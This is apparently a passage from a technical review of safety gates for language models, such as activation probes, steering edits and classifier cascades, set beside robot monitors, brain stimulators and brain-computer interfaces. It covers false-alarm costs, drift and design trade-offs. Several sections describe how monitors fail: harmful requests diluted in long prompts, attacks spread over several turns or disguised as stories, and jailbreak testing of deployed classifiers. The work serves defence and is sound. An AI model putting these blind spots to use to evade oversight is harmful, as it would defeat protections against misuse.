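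One monitor raised an alarm when a robot arm stopped making progress. With the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor detected 87.9% of those failures. An early stop saved about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm added about 1.24, so one false alarm cancelled the savings from almost 14 correct ones. The monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%, and using it raised the average effort needed to complete a task by 28%.

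A detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save about 0.23 resets per failure. But acting on its alarms would help only if the false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8–3.3%, or 2.0–2.4% with the other policy the researchers tested.

In 15 comparisons across several test conditions, no real monitor reliably reduced cost compared with never intervening, although the same monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on detection accuracy and timing. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms on the test data.

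Monitoring robots can sometimes help. In separate evaluations on a deliberately weakened policy that failed 34% of the time, one monitor reduced costs slightly. The response to an alarm also mattered. Replacing the reset with a scripted recovery movement cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, though still not enough to show a reliable gain on the two main policies.

The break-even rates are low because every failure in the study was a timeout that damaged nothing. If each failure also did damage as bad as one reset, and a correct alarm prevented that damage, the first monitor's break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and its false-alarm rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. A safety gate for a language model is usually meant to prevent something worse than wasted time, so more false alarms are acceptable than with these robots.

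#### Misleading tests of a detector

The robot results also show how a detector can look better than it is. Every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so a score that just counted elapsed steps had a perfect AUROC of 1. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues scored the progress monitor only on an early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.64.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can also change on new tasks. One monitor was set to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but it gave them in an average of 26.5% on tasks it hadn't seen.

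Even the rate-matched random gate is a limited test. Real monitors beat random alarms in five of 15 comparisons, but a deliberately reversed version of the progress monitor also beat random alarms in all four of its comparisons. Beating random alarms shows that a gate's timing is useful in some way. To show that the gate is worth having, a developer also has to compare it with leaving the system alone.

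### A brain stimulator that fires a thousand times a day

Responsive neurostimulators for epilepsy trigger far more often than patients have seizures, yet patients do well with them. Surgeons implant the stimulator in the skull and place electrodes where the patient's seizures begin. A doctor programs the device to detect abnormal patterns of brain activity and respond to each with a short burst of current.

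*Nine-year prospective efficacy and safety of brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal epilepsy* (Nair, Laxer and colleagues, 2020) reports on 256 patients who received NeuroPace's device. The device averaged 1,028 detections a day, with a range of 5 to 3,091, but stimulated for only 3.4 minutes a day, or about 0.24% of the time. In a later study of ordinary care, NeuroPace (2025) reports similar figures of 1,077 detections and 3.6 minutes a day.

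Seizures were much rarer. Among 81 of the trial patients, *State-dependent effects of responsive neurostimulation depend on seizure localization* reports a median of one seizure a day in the brain recordings. If the device should fire only for seizures, roughly one trigger in a thousand was correct. This estimate is loose because it compares an average with a median and because one seizure can cause several detections.

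Sun and Morrell (2014), in *Closed-loop Neurostimulation*, reject this way of counting. They call false positives "not relevant to this stimulation approach" because the device doesn't predict seizures, and nobody can know which abnormal patterns would have become seizures. They have a point, because the patterns are themselves signs of epilepsy. But the patient's goal is fewer seizures, and most triggers occur when no seizure is under way.

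The best evidence of benefit comes from a blinded trial with 191 patients. Over 12 weeks, seizures fell by 37.9% in patients who received stimulation and by 17.3% in those whose device was implanted but not stimulating. Side effects were about equally common in both groups.

The improvement grew over the years. Nair and colleagues report a median reduction of 58% after three years and 75% after nine. *Multicenter Post-approval Study of the RNS System in Focal Epilepsy* found a median reduction of 82% after three years in ordinary care. These long-term figures are less certain than the trial result because there was no comparison group. In the nine-year study, which NeuroPace funded, doctors could also change patients' medication. Only 162 of the 256 patients completed that study, but analyses that accounted for dropouts gave similar results.

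The device can trigger so often because each stimulation does the patient very little harm. A typical response lasts about a fifth of a second. Nair and colleagues found no serious side effects from the stimulation itself over nine years, although 12.1% of patients had a serious infection at the implant site. *Sleep disruption is not observed with brain‐responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy* found no sleep disruption in six patients, some of whom received more than 2,000 stimulations a day. In Vasudev and colleagues' terms, the disruption rate is close to zero, so even a modest recovery rate is enough for intervention to help.

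In the robot experiment, by contrast, about two-thirds of the progress monitor's alarms were correct, but acting on them still made things worse. An operator therefore can't decide whether to use a gate from its precision alone, and also needs to know how much harm a false trigger does. A language-model gate that makes a small correction to one token can fire often without much harm, but a gate like CAST, which makes the model refuse for the rest of the answer, needs to be right much more often.

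The epilepsy results don't show that the timing of the pulses matters, because the blinded trial compared stimulation with no stimulation and had no group that received the same number of pulses at random times. Nair and colleagues suggest that the gradual improvement may reflect slow changes in the brain caused by stimulation. If so, part of the benefit could come from the accumulated dose, and a fixed schedule might provide some of that benefit. The trials also differ from chatbot use because every patient had epilepsy and could benefit from the stimulation, whereas most chatbot users have nothing to gain from a safety edit.

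### A keyword for inner speech

When a false trigger would be harmful, a designer can keep the system locked until the user gives a deliberate signal. Kunz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, using a brain-computer interface that decodes words a person only imagines saying. Such a device could reveal thoughts the user meant to keep private, so they kept the decoder locked until the user imagined an unusual phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised with more than 98% accuracy.

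If the device misses the unlocking phrase, the user has to spend a few seconds imagining it again, whereas a false trigger could expose a private thought. Choosing a phrase that hardly ever occurs in ordinary thinking makes sense because it keeps false triggers rare even if the detector is imperfect. Accuracy in short test sessions doesn't show how often the device would unlock by mistake during a whole day of thought.

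The keyword works because the user wants the device to recognise it. Someone trying to misuse a language model wants the opposite.

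## Drift, recalibration and the lessons of brain-computer interfaces

A detector's error rates hold only while its input signals stay similar to those it was fitted on. In brain-computer interfaces, the signals can drift too far in less than a week. Users quickly notice when the decoder is out of date, because the cursor goes the wrong way. When a safety gate on a language model stops detecting risky requests, there is no such sign.

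### Why decoders go stale

Engineers train a decoder during a calibration session, in which the user attempts movements or sentences shown on a screen. The decoder learns how each electrode's signal relates to what the user intends. But an electrode picks up whichever neurons are near its tip, so a tiny movement can change which neurons it records. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) also lists electrode faults, cell death and the body's reaction to the implant as causes of signal change. The set of recorded signals can change within days or even hours, according to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*. Changes in the user, including learning and shifts in mental strategy, are another cause, according to *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical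 neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024).

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, distinguish two kinds of drift. In a baseline shift, an electrode's signal becomes stronger or weaker overall but still responds to the same direction of movement. In a tuning change, it starts to respond to a different direction. In the probe formula σ(w·h + b), the equivalent of a baseline shift requires a new constant b, and the equivalent of a tuning change requires new weights w.

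Baseline shifts are much easier to repair than tuning changes. The researchers measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the intended movement that a decoder explains. A negative R² means the decoder did worse than always guessing the average. In one example of a baseline shift, correcting the averages raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23. In an example of a tuning change, the same correction left R² at about zero, while a newly trained decoder reached 0.53.

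### How fast performance falls

Wilson and colleagues analysed 73 sessions over five years with T5, a man with a spinal cord injury who took part in a clinical trial of implanted electrodes. Between sessions one to two weeks apart, the median baseline shift was enough to push the cursor about 79% as hard as the user's greatest effort, which made control almost impossible. The weights of decoders trained on each of the two sessions typically differed by an angle of 71°, compared with 41° for decoders trained within one session.

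Other decoders left without recalibration lasted for anything from a few days to three months:

| User and task | Early performance | Later performance |
|---|---|---|
| T5, cursor (Wilson and colleagues) | R² of 0.39 | 0.21 after one to two weeks |
| Monkey, wrist force (Karpowicz and colleagues) | R² of 0.84 | 0.14 within five days |
| Monkey, reaching (Karpowicz and colleagues) | R² of 0.83 | 0.02 within five days |
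| T5, cursor (Pun and colleagues) | Direction wrong by 40° | 59° from day 12 |
| T11, cursor (Pun and colleagues) | Direction wrong by 27° | 88° from day 100 |

A cursor moving at random would be off by 90° on average, so T11's decoder had become nearly useless after working well for about three months. T11 used a recurrent neural network and T5 a simpler linear decoder, which may explain part of the difference, but the two participants are also different people with different implants.

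The decline isn't always steady. With a fixed decoder, T5 took 6.8 seconds to reach a target on day 14 and 3.6 seconds on day 28, apparently because his neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern. One good test therefore doesn't prove that drift has stopped.

Much of the human evidence comes from T5, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that his signals may be unusually unstable. Some patterns in neural activity also last far longer than any single electrode's signal. In *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024) aligned recordings of imagined reaching from two people over 1,106 and 871 days. The patterns remained stable once aligned, which suggests that a decoder could keep working if engineers updated the mapping from the electrodes to those patterns.

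### Realigning the signals

Neurons in the motor cortex tend to be active together, so a few shared patterns describe most of what a hundred electrodes record. Alignment methods find these patterns on a new day, rotate them to match those from a reference day, and then apply the original decoder. They don't need a record of what the user was trying to do.

*Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces* (Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) used factor analysis to find the patterns. The method restored control under several kinds of instability and across multiple days, and could outperform recalibration with known targets. Wilson and colleagues note that the test was done in monkeys and lasted five days.

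NoMAD, from Karpowicz and colleagues, also uses how activity changes from moment to moment. The researchers train a recurrent network on the reference day to model these changes, then freeze it. On a later day, they train a small network to transform the new signals so that the frozen network's internal states have nearly the same distribution as before. They tested NoMAD on recordings from one monkey over 95 days and from another over 38 days, using every pair of sessions. The half-life in the table is the estimated time for the decoded signal to lose half its strength relative to noise.

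| Method | Wrist force: median R² | Half-life (days) | Reaching: median R² | Half-life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned factor analysis | 0.59 | 45 | 0.17 | 1 |
| ADAN, a neural-network alignment method | 0.65 | 77 | 0.29 | 7 |
| NoMAD | 0.91 | 209 | 0.78 | 58 |

Both of NoMAD's half-lives are extrapolations, because they are longer than the recordings used to estimate them. The tests also used stored data, and the monkeys never controlled anything with the decoder. NoMAD did well with human data too, but only within two sessions with participant T11.

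Alignment has done worse in longer human tests. On day 12 of a one-month test with T5, factor-analysis alignment was no better than a fixed decoder. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the method sometimes fails to find the right rotation for the patterns, because activity during movements in all directions forms a nearly symmetrical cloud.

They also tried aligning each day to the previous one, which involves smaller changes. In a 60-day simulation, this worked much better than aligning directly to the first day, but users still took twice as long to reach targets as they did with daily supervised recalibration. Each daily alignment adds a small error, and the errors accumulate because the method doesn't correct earlier ones. More data slowed the accumulation but didn't reverse it.

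### Retraining on corrected output

A decoder can also keep itself up to date by treating its own past output as training data, provided that something corrects the mistakes first. Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested this with T5, who wrote sentences by imagining handwriting. After each sentence, their system, CORP, did the following:

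1. The decoder turned neural activity into probabilities for each letter.
2. A language model used these to find the most plausible sentence.
3. The system took that sentence as the correct answer and retrained the decoder on it, mixing in older data so that the decoder wouldn't forget what it had learned.

Retraining took about nine seconds, compared with 36 seconds to write a sentence. Over 15 sessions in 403 days, the word error rate averaged 6.2% with CORP and 26.5% with the original decoder. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. In a reanalysis of part of the data, the error rate was 3.7% with CORP and 2.1% with retraining on the true sentences. Factor-analysis alignment barely helped, with an error rate of 23.0% against 23.2% without recalibration, perhaps because handwriting involves more complex neural activity than moving a cursor.

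These figures may slightly overstate CORP's performance because T5 was copying sentences from a screen. Real messages contain names, slang and half-finished thoughts, which would be harder for a language model to correct.

Cursor movement has no grammar to guide recalibration, so Wilson and colleagues used the user's likely targets instead. Their statistical model looks back over the cursor's path, estimates which target the user was aiming for and how certain that is, and retrains the decoder accordingly. In the 60-day simulation, reaching a target took 1.50 seconds with this method, 1.54 with supervised recalibration and 9.57 with a fixed decoder. In the one-month test with T5, the method consistently did better than alignment and a fixed decoder.

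Speech provides some of the longest recordings. In *NeuroLens*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data from the speech interface that Card and colleagues described in 2024, in which a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) attempted 9,498 sentences. The data cover 45 sessions over 20 months. NeuroLens adapts to each new day using statistics from a few calibration trials. On one part of FALCON, a benchmark for decoding across days, it more than doubled the score of the best earlier method when neither had any data from the new day. But Lyu and colleagues suggest retraining the entire model for tasks, such as speech, where a few trials may not be enough. In 2026, the more demanding interfaces may therefore still need substantial recalibration.

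### Learning from one's own mistakes

Self-recalibration can also make a decoder worse. If the decoder mistakes an "a" for an "o" and then trains on that output, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. When Fan and colleagues removed the language model, so that CORP trained on the decoder's raw output, the character error rate was 19.2% instead of 4.8%. Training for too long on imperfect labels also raised the error rate, even with the language model in place.

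The language model helps because its information about the right answer doesn't come from the electrodes. In the cursor method, the user provides similar outside information. When the decoder sends the cursor off course, the user sees the error and steers back, so the path still reveals the intended target. In simulations, the method repaired decoders that had already drifted badly. On stored recordings, it failed when the drift was large, because no user could correct the cursor.

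Users also complicate recalibration by learning to compensate for a decoder's faults, which changes the activity that the decoder will train on next. If the decoder changes at the same time, user and decoder each adapt to an outdated version of the other. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the alignment method in their experiment might have done better if T5, who switched between decoders within each session, had had time to get used to it.

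An operator who retrains a probe on its own decisions would face the same problem. Risky conversations that the probe missed would enter the new training data labelled as safe. If the probe lost a tenth of the kinds of risk it could still catch in each round of retraining, it would catch only 35% of the original kinds after ten rounds. The labels need to come from another source, such as a human reviewer or a classifier that reads the text, and they have to cover conversations that didn't trigger the gate.

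A chatbot's users are also a less reliable source of correction than T5 was. They often rephrase a harmless request that was refused, which is useful evidence of a false trigger, but those who make harmful requests have no reason to report the ones that get through.

### Detecting drift without labels

Ideally, an operator would know when to recalibrate without having to label new data. MINDFUL, a method from Pun and colleagues, compares the last minute of neural activity with activity from a period when the decoder worked well. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

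The best version of the score used the decoder's output as well as the neural signals. Its correlation with the error in cursor direction was 0.93 for T11 over 142 days and 0.72 for T5 over 28 days. T11's data consisted mostly of a long good period followed by a bad one, so the high correlation partly reflects the difference in scores between the two periods. The study still shows that a shift in the signals alone can be a sign that the decoder is failing.

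The same calculation would work on a language model's activations, but the result would need more careful interpretation. T5 and T11 did the same task in every session, so a change in their signals usually meant that something had gone wrong. A chatbot's activations will change whenever its users change the subject, even if the probe still works.

### Thresholds in adaptive stimulators

An adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease needs a beta signal that stays usable for years. Caffi, Romito and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed one patient for 11 months. The frequency of the beta peak hardly changed, and the middle half of the daily values spanned less than 5% of the median. A stimulator set to that frequency would therefore have kept detecting the signal.

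The strength of the signal was much less constant. While the patient was awake, its median was 95 nanovolts on continuous stimulation and 220 on adaptive stimulation. Doctors had chosen the initial thresholds after a day of continuous stimulation, then rechecked them at later visits. Strong beta activity usually accompanies worse symptoms, but the patient's movement scores were slightly better on adaptive stimulation. In this patient, changing the treatment seems to have changed how signal strength related to symptoms.

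Medtronic's device helps clinicians spot a stimulator stuck at one limit, as several were in Busch and colleagues' study. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes a daily chart of the share of time the signal spent below, between and above the thresholds. If the signal is nearly always on one side, the thresholds may need retuning.

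Caffi and colleagues' patient also experienced a silent failure. The device, from another company, sometimes falsely detected a sensor failure and switched itself to continuous stimulation. The patient didn't know about the switch and asked for an appointment because the treatment was working less well. Falling back on a constant setting is a sensible safeguard, but the device alerted nobody, and a patient who felt no difference might never have learned of it.

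### A frozen model with changing inputs

As long as a language model's weights stay the same, a probe's reading of a given text won't drift. But users can send text unlike anything in the probe's training data.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts placed a harmful request before, after or within large amounts of ordinary code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

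| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest score at runtime | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

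The linear probe failed because it averages its scores over the entire prompt. A harmful request of 500 tokens makes up about 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even a very high score for the request barely changes the average. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh a few hundred harmful ones.

Using only the highest score avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. As a compromise, the rolling probe calculates a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so one odd token has less influence but a short harmful passage still counts. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, produced a similar design after trying about 2,500.

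Training on long prompts worked as well as any redesign but cost 22 times as much. The better designs needed only short training prompts, so they are also cheaper to refit. The rolling probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another model disguised as part of a story.

The linear probe missed 99% of long attacks even though the model hadn't changed. It also raised few false alarms, as a working probe would on harmless traffic, so the failure would have been very hard to notice from its alarms.

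When inputs drift, fixed steering can keep working but do more damage, as Yang and colleagues' vector did on prompts in new languages.

### When the model itself changes

A new model version changes the activations directly. Kramár and colleagues' main tests used one version of Gemini, so they provide little evidence about this case. How well an old probe or vector fits depends on how much the new model differs from the old one. Light fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so it may leave many directions nearly unchanged. There is no reason to expect a model trained from scratch to represent anything along the same directions as its predecessor, and its activations may not even have the same number of dimensions.

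If the useful direction in the new model is at an angle θ to the old vector, only a share cos θ of each push goes in the useful direction. At 71°, the typical angle between T5's decoders after a week or two, that share is about a third. For two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its size is typically less than 2%, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

The side effects don't shrink in the same way, because the push is as long as before. Under the earlier formula for a fixed edit, πHbα − cα², the harm prevented at the best strength is exactly twice the cost of the side effects. If the benefit is proportional to cos θ and the cost stays the same, the net benefit becomes

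(2 cos θ − 1) × the original net benefit

The edit's net benefit reaches zero at 60°. At 71°, the edit does net harm equal to about a third of the good it used to do, even though it still pushes partly in the right direction. Beyond 90°, it makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. The calculation assumes that the operator keeps the old strength, as would happen if nobody checked.

Both parts of a gated edit can become outdated. The vector can stop pointing in the intended direction, as described above, and the probe's scores may stop correlating with risk. The old threshold could then be so high that no score reaches it, or so low that nearly every score does.

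Recalibration is much easier for a model than for a brain. The operator usually knows when the model version changes, whereas an electrode moves without warning. The operator can also run the probe's original training texts through the new model and refit the probe. Labels that describe the text, such as "asks for help with a cyberattack", remain correct. Labels that describe the model's behaviour, such as whether its answer derailed, have to be collected again because the new model will answer differently.

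### How each design fails

A stale gate can fail in several ways, and only some of them show up in its trigger rate. The earlier gate, for example, catches 90% of risky conversations and fires on 1% of safe ones, with one conversation in a thousand risky. Suppose the scores of risky and safe conversations follow bell curves of the same width.

| Change in the scores | Risky conversations caught | Share of all conversations that trigger |
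|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.1% |
| All fall by one standard deviation | 61% | 0.1% |
| All rise by one standard deviation | 99% | 9.3% |
| Only the risky ones fall, by two standard deviations | 24% | 1.0% |

In the second and third rows, a baseline shift changes the trigger rate about tenfold, so a daily chart like the one for brain stimulators would show it at once. If the rate rises, users will probably complain as well. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the gate misses three-quarters of the risky conversations, yet the trigger rate barely changes, since nearly all of the triggers were already false.

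To catch this failure, the operator has to send the gate prompts known to be risky. A hundred such prompts a day would make a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 24% obvious. Reviewing ordinary traffic is far less efficient. Even with the gate missing 76% of risky conversations, a reviewer would have to read about 1,300 conversations that didn't trigger it to find one miss. Some review is still worthwhile, since test prompts cover only the risks that somebody has thought of.

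A fixed edit stays on even when it is stale, so the operator can't detect staleness by counting how often it is active. The unwanted behaviour may become more common because the vector has gone stale or because users are asking for different things. To find out which, the operator can run a sample of current prompts with and without the edit. If the unwanted behaviour is equally common in both sets of answers, the edit has stopped helping. If the edited answers are also less accurate or relevant, the edit is doing harm. After a model update, the operator can rebuild the vector from the original examples and measure its angle to the old one before users see the updated model's answers.

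These checks also become outdated. A probe can still catch every prompt in last year's test set after attackers have changed their methods, so the operator has to keep adding new prompts.

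## Choosing a design when failures are costly

Switching from a triggered edit to a fixed one prevents a few more failures but adds many side effects, which are easier to justify when the failures are more severe.

### How bad does a failure have to be?

The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result. Suppose an operator has one edit and can either leave it on or put it behind a gate. A share π of requests is risky, and each of these leads to a failure with harm H unless the edit prevents it, which it does in a share e of cases. On a safe request, the edit makes the reply worse by an average cost c. The gate has a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f. The average net benefit per request is then

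fixed: πeH − (1 − π)c

triggered: πteH − (1 − π)fc

The fixed edit is better when

H/c > (1 − π)(1 − f) / (π(1 − t)e)

If one request in 10,000 is risky, a million requests include 100 risky ones. A gate that catches 95% of risky requests misses five of these, and a fixed edit that works 60% of the time would prevent three of those five failures. If the gate fires on 1% of safe requests, the fixed edit would also alter about 990,000 safe replies that the gate would have left alone. The right-hand side is therefore about 330,000, which is the number of safe replies that suffer side effects for each extra failure prevented.

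If the side effects cost the average user one cent, that comes to $3,300 per failure prevented. This is a low price for preventing a failure that could kill someone, but a high one for preventing a rude answer. Side effects can also be much worse. An edit that lowered accuracy by three percentage points, the limit in Raj's middle capability budget, would cause about 10,000 more wrong answers for each extra failure it prevented.

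The ratio falls quickly as risky requests become more common or the gate misses more of them:

| Share of requests that are risky | Gate catches 99% | Gate catches 95% | Gate catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,600,000 | 330,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 160,000 | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 16,000 | 3,300 | 330 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,500 | 300 | 30 |

False triggers hardly affect the choice between the triggered and fixed edits, because the fixed edit is already on for every safe request. In the original example, the fixed edit becomes the better of the two once a failure is 330,000 times as bad as the side effects on one reply. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% only lowers that ratio to 300,000. False triggers matter much more when the alternative is to do nothing. In the same example, the triggered edit beats doing nothing at a ratio of about 175, while the fixed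 edit needs about 17,000.

The assumption in the formula that most favours the fixed edit is that both edits work equally well when on. If the fixed edit has to be weaker and prevents only 50% of failures, the triggered edit still prevents 57% (95% of 60%), and the fixed edit cannot be the better choice however severe the harm from each failure. Severe harm favours the fixed edit only if it prevents more failures overall than the triggered edit.

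The formula also leaves out several things:

- Correlated misses. The probe and the edit may depend on the same representation of risk inside the model, so a request that fools one may resist the other. If the edit works in only 10% of the missed cases, the ratio rises to about 2 million.
- Drift. If the gate's catch rate drops to 24%, as in the earlier example of a stale gate, the ratio falls to about 22,000, and the operator may not know.
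- The cost of monitoring. Building, testing and refitting a detector takes work, which counts slightly in favour of the fixed edit.

Operators will rarely know the inputs to this calculation well. If the base rate and the miss rate could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Operators can still use the calculation to rule out a design when the ratio is far from the threshold.

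### What AI companies deploy

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes to protect their production models from misuse. Anthropic's system responds by refusing. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their system's response only as a "misuse mitigation" that can run in place of ordinary generation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

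1. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each exchange. It smooths its scores across neighbouring tokens.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

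Anthropic ran this two-stage system as a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The second stage thus cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged. Even so, if one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct. Anthropic can accept this share of wrong refusals because the system refuses so few requests overall.

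The researchers compared this system with three earlier ones. They paid testers to look for jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced detailed enough answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
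| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is more certain than the gain in security, because a single discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true discovery rate higher than the first system's. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

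A probe and a separate classifier seem to work well together because they make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together. This partly addresses the concern that a second detector will repeat the first one's errors.

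Kramár and colleagues' work on probes helped Google develop the ones it now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds, which used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high and passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one.

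To set the probe's threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests are far more common than attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, each missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as each false alarm.

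### Blocking an answer or correcting it

A major advantage of blocking is that it stops every risky request the detector catches. In the earlier example, the gate catches 95 of every 100 risky requests. Blocking them prevents 95 failures, whereas an edit that works 60% of the time prevents 57. Blocking also avoids edits that change their own detector's readings, and it doesn't need a new steering vector for each model.

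A refusal is also easy to count and investigate. At Anthropic's rate, a million requests would produce about 500 refusals, which people could review. When steering is triggered falsely, it can make an answer slightly worse without the user or the operator recognising the cause.

The main argument for correcting an answer rather than refusing is that false triggers can do less damage. In Anthropic's system, the probe flags 110 times as much traffic as the system refuses. If a steered reply did less than 1/110 as much harm to a user as a refusal, steering everything the probe flagged would do less total harm to safe requests than the current refusals. It would also affect some risky requests that the second stage wrongly clears. A strong safety edit is probably not that harmless, given the damage that refusal vectors did to ordinary answers, but a mild correction might be.

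Some failures are also poorly suited to blocking. A system can refuse a request for weapon instructions, but when a chatbot gradually starts to encourage a user's delusions, there is no single bad request to refuse. Cutting off a distressed user could also be harmful. Activation capping is more promising in such cases because it lets the conversation continue.

Blocking therefore seems the better choice for narrow, severe kinds of misuse that a detector can recognise, and correction seems better for gradual changes in how a model behaves. But the companies' results are weak evidence against steering, because their experiments compared detectors with one another and did not compare blocking with steering. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could use the classifier's signals to influence the model's choice of words, which would bring their system closer to steering.

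### A weak fixed edit with a stronger triggered one

A trigger shouldn't be the only protection when a single failure would be very damaging, because people can deliberately evade detectors. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The people who deliberately evade a detector may also be the most likely to do serious harm.

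An operator can combine the designs by keeping a weak edit on all the time and adding a gate that switches to a stronger edit when it detects risk. The weak edit should use a setting that has already passed a capability test like Raj's.

Suppose the strong edit prevents 60% of failures, and a floor one-third as strong prevents 20%. If side effects grow with the square of the strength, the floor has one-ninth of the strong edit's side effects. The table shows what each design would do in a million requests, of which 100 are risky.

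| Design | Failures prevented, gate catching 95% | Gate catching 24% | Gate not working | Side effects, in fully steered safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, full strength | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| Triggered | 57 | 14 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Floor and trigger | 58 | 30 | 20 | 120,000 |

The last column assumes that the gate fires on 1% of safe requests. When the gate works well, the floor prevents only one more failure and makes the side effects twelve times as large. Most of the floor's value comes when the gate is stale or broken.

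The less an operator trusts the gate, the stronger the floor should be. If an edit's benefit is proportional to its strength and its harm to the square of its strength, the best floor behind a gate that catches 95% of risky requests is about one-twentieth as strong as the best fixed edit used alone. If the gate actually catches only 24%, the best floor is about three-quarters as strong. An operator who suspects that attackers can get past the gate should therefore choose a stronger floor than the gate's test results suggest.

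The minimum stimulation levels in ADAPT-PD served the same purpose. In earlier trials, adaptive stimulation could fall to zero, and Stanslaski and colleagues note that this sometimes let Parkinson's symptoms return. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD therefore set each patient's minimum at a level that still gave acceptable relief.

A floor, meaning a weak intervention that is always on, can make the detector less accurate. In *A clinical grade neurostimulation implant for hierarchical control of physiological activity*, Benjaber, Zamora and colleagues (2025) tested a device that gives weak stimulation all the time and switches to a stronger, faster pattern when it detects a seizure. They played recorded brain signals into a tank of salt water containing the device. Its AUROC for detecting seizures was 0.995 without stimulation and 0.922 with it. The researchers call this loss modest and unlikely to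 affect clinical use.

The difference between an AUROC of 0.995 and one of 0.922 could matter a great deal for rare events. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector with the higher AUROC catches about 91% of seizures at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the other catches about 37%. The tank also couldn't show how a living brain would respond.

This problem is easier to solve in a language model. At the layer where the floor adds αv, it changes a linear probe's sum by the constant α(w·v), which the operator can cancel by adjusting the probe's constant term, b. The effect is less regular at later layers, but the floor itself never changes, so the operator can train the probe with the floor switched on. The stronger edit would still disturb the probe's readings whenever it was active.

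The floor could also differ between products. The same implant can follow a daily schedule, and in another tank test Benjaber and colleagues gave it a higher baseline at night, when a threshold based on daytime brain activity never triggered. An operator usually knows whether a model is running in a coding tool or a companionship app, and could set a different floor for each without a detector. But the steering experiments tested fixed and gated edits separately, so the benefit of combining them in a language model has been calculated but not measured.

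### What should happen when the detector fails

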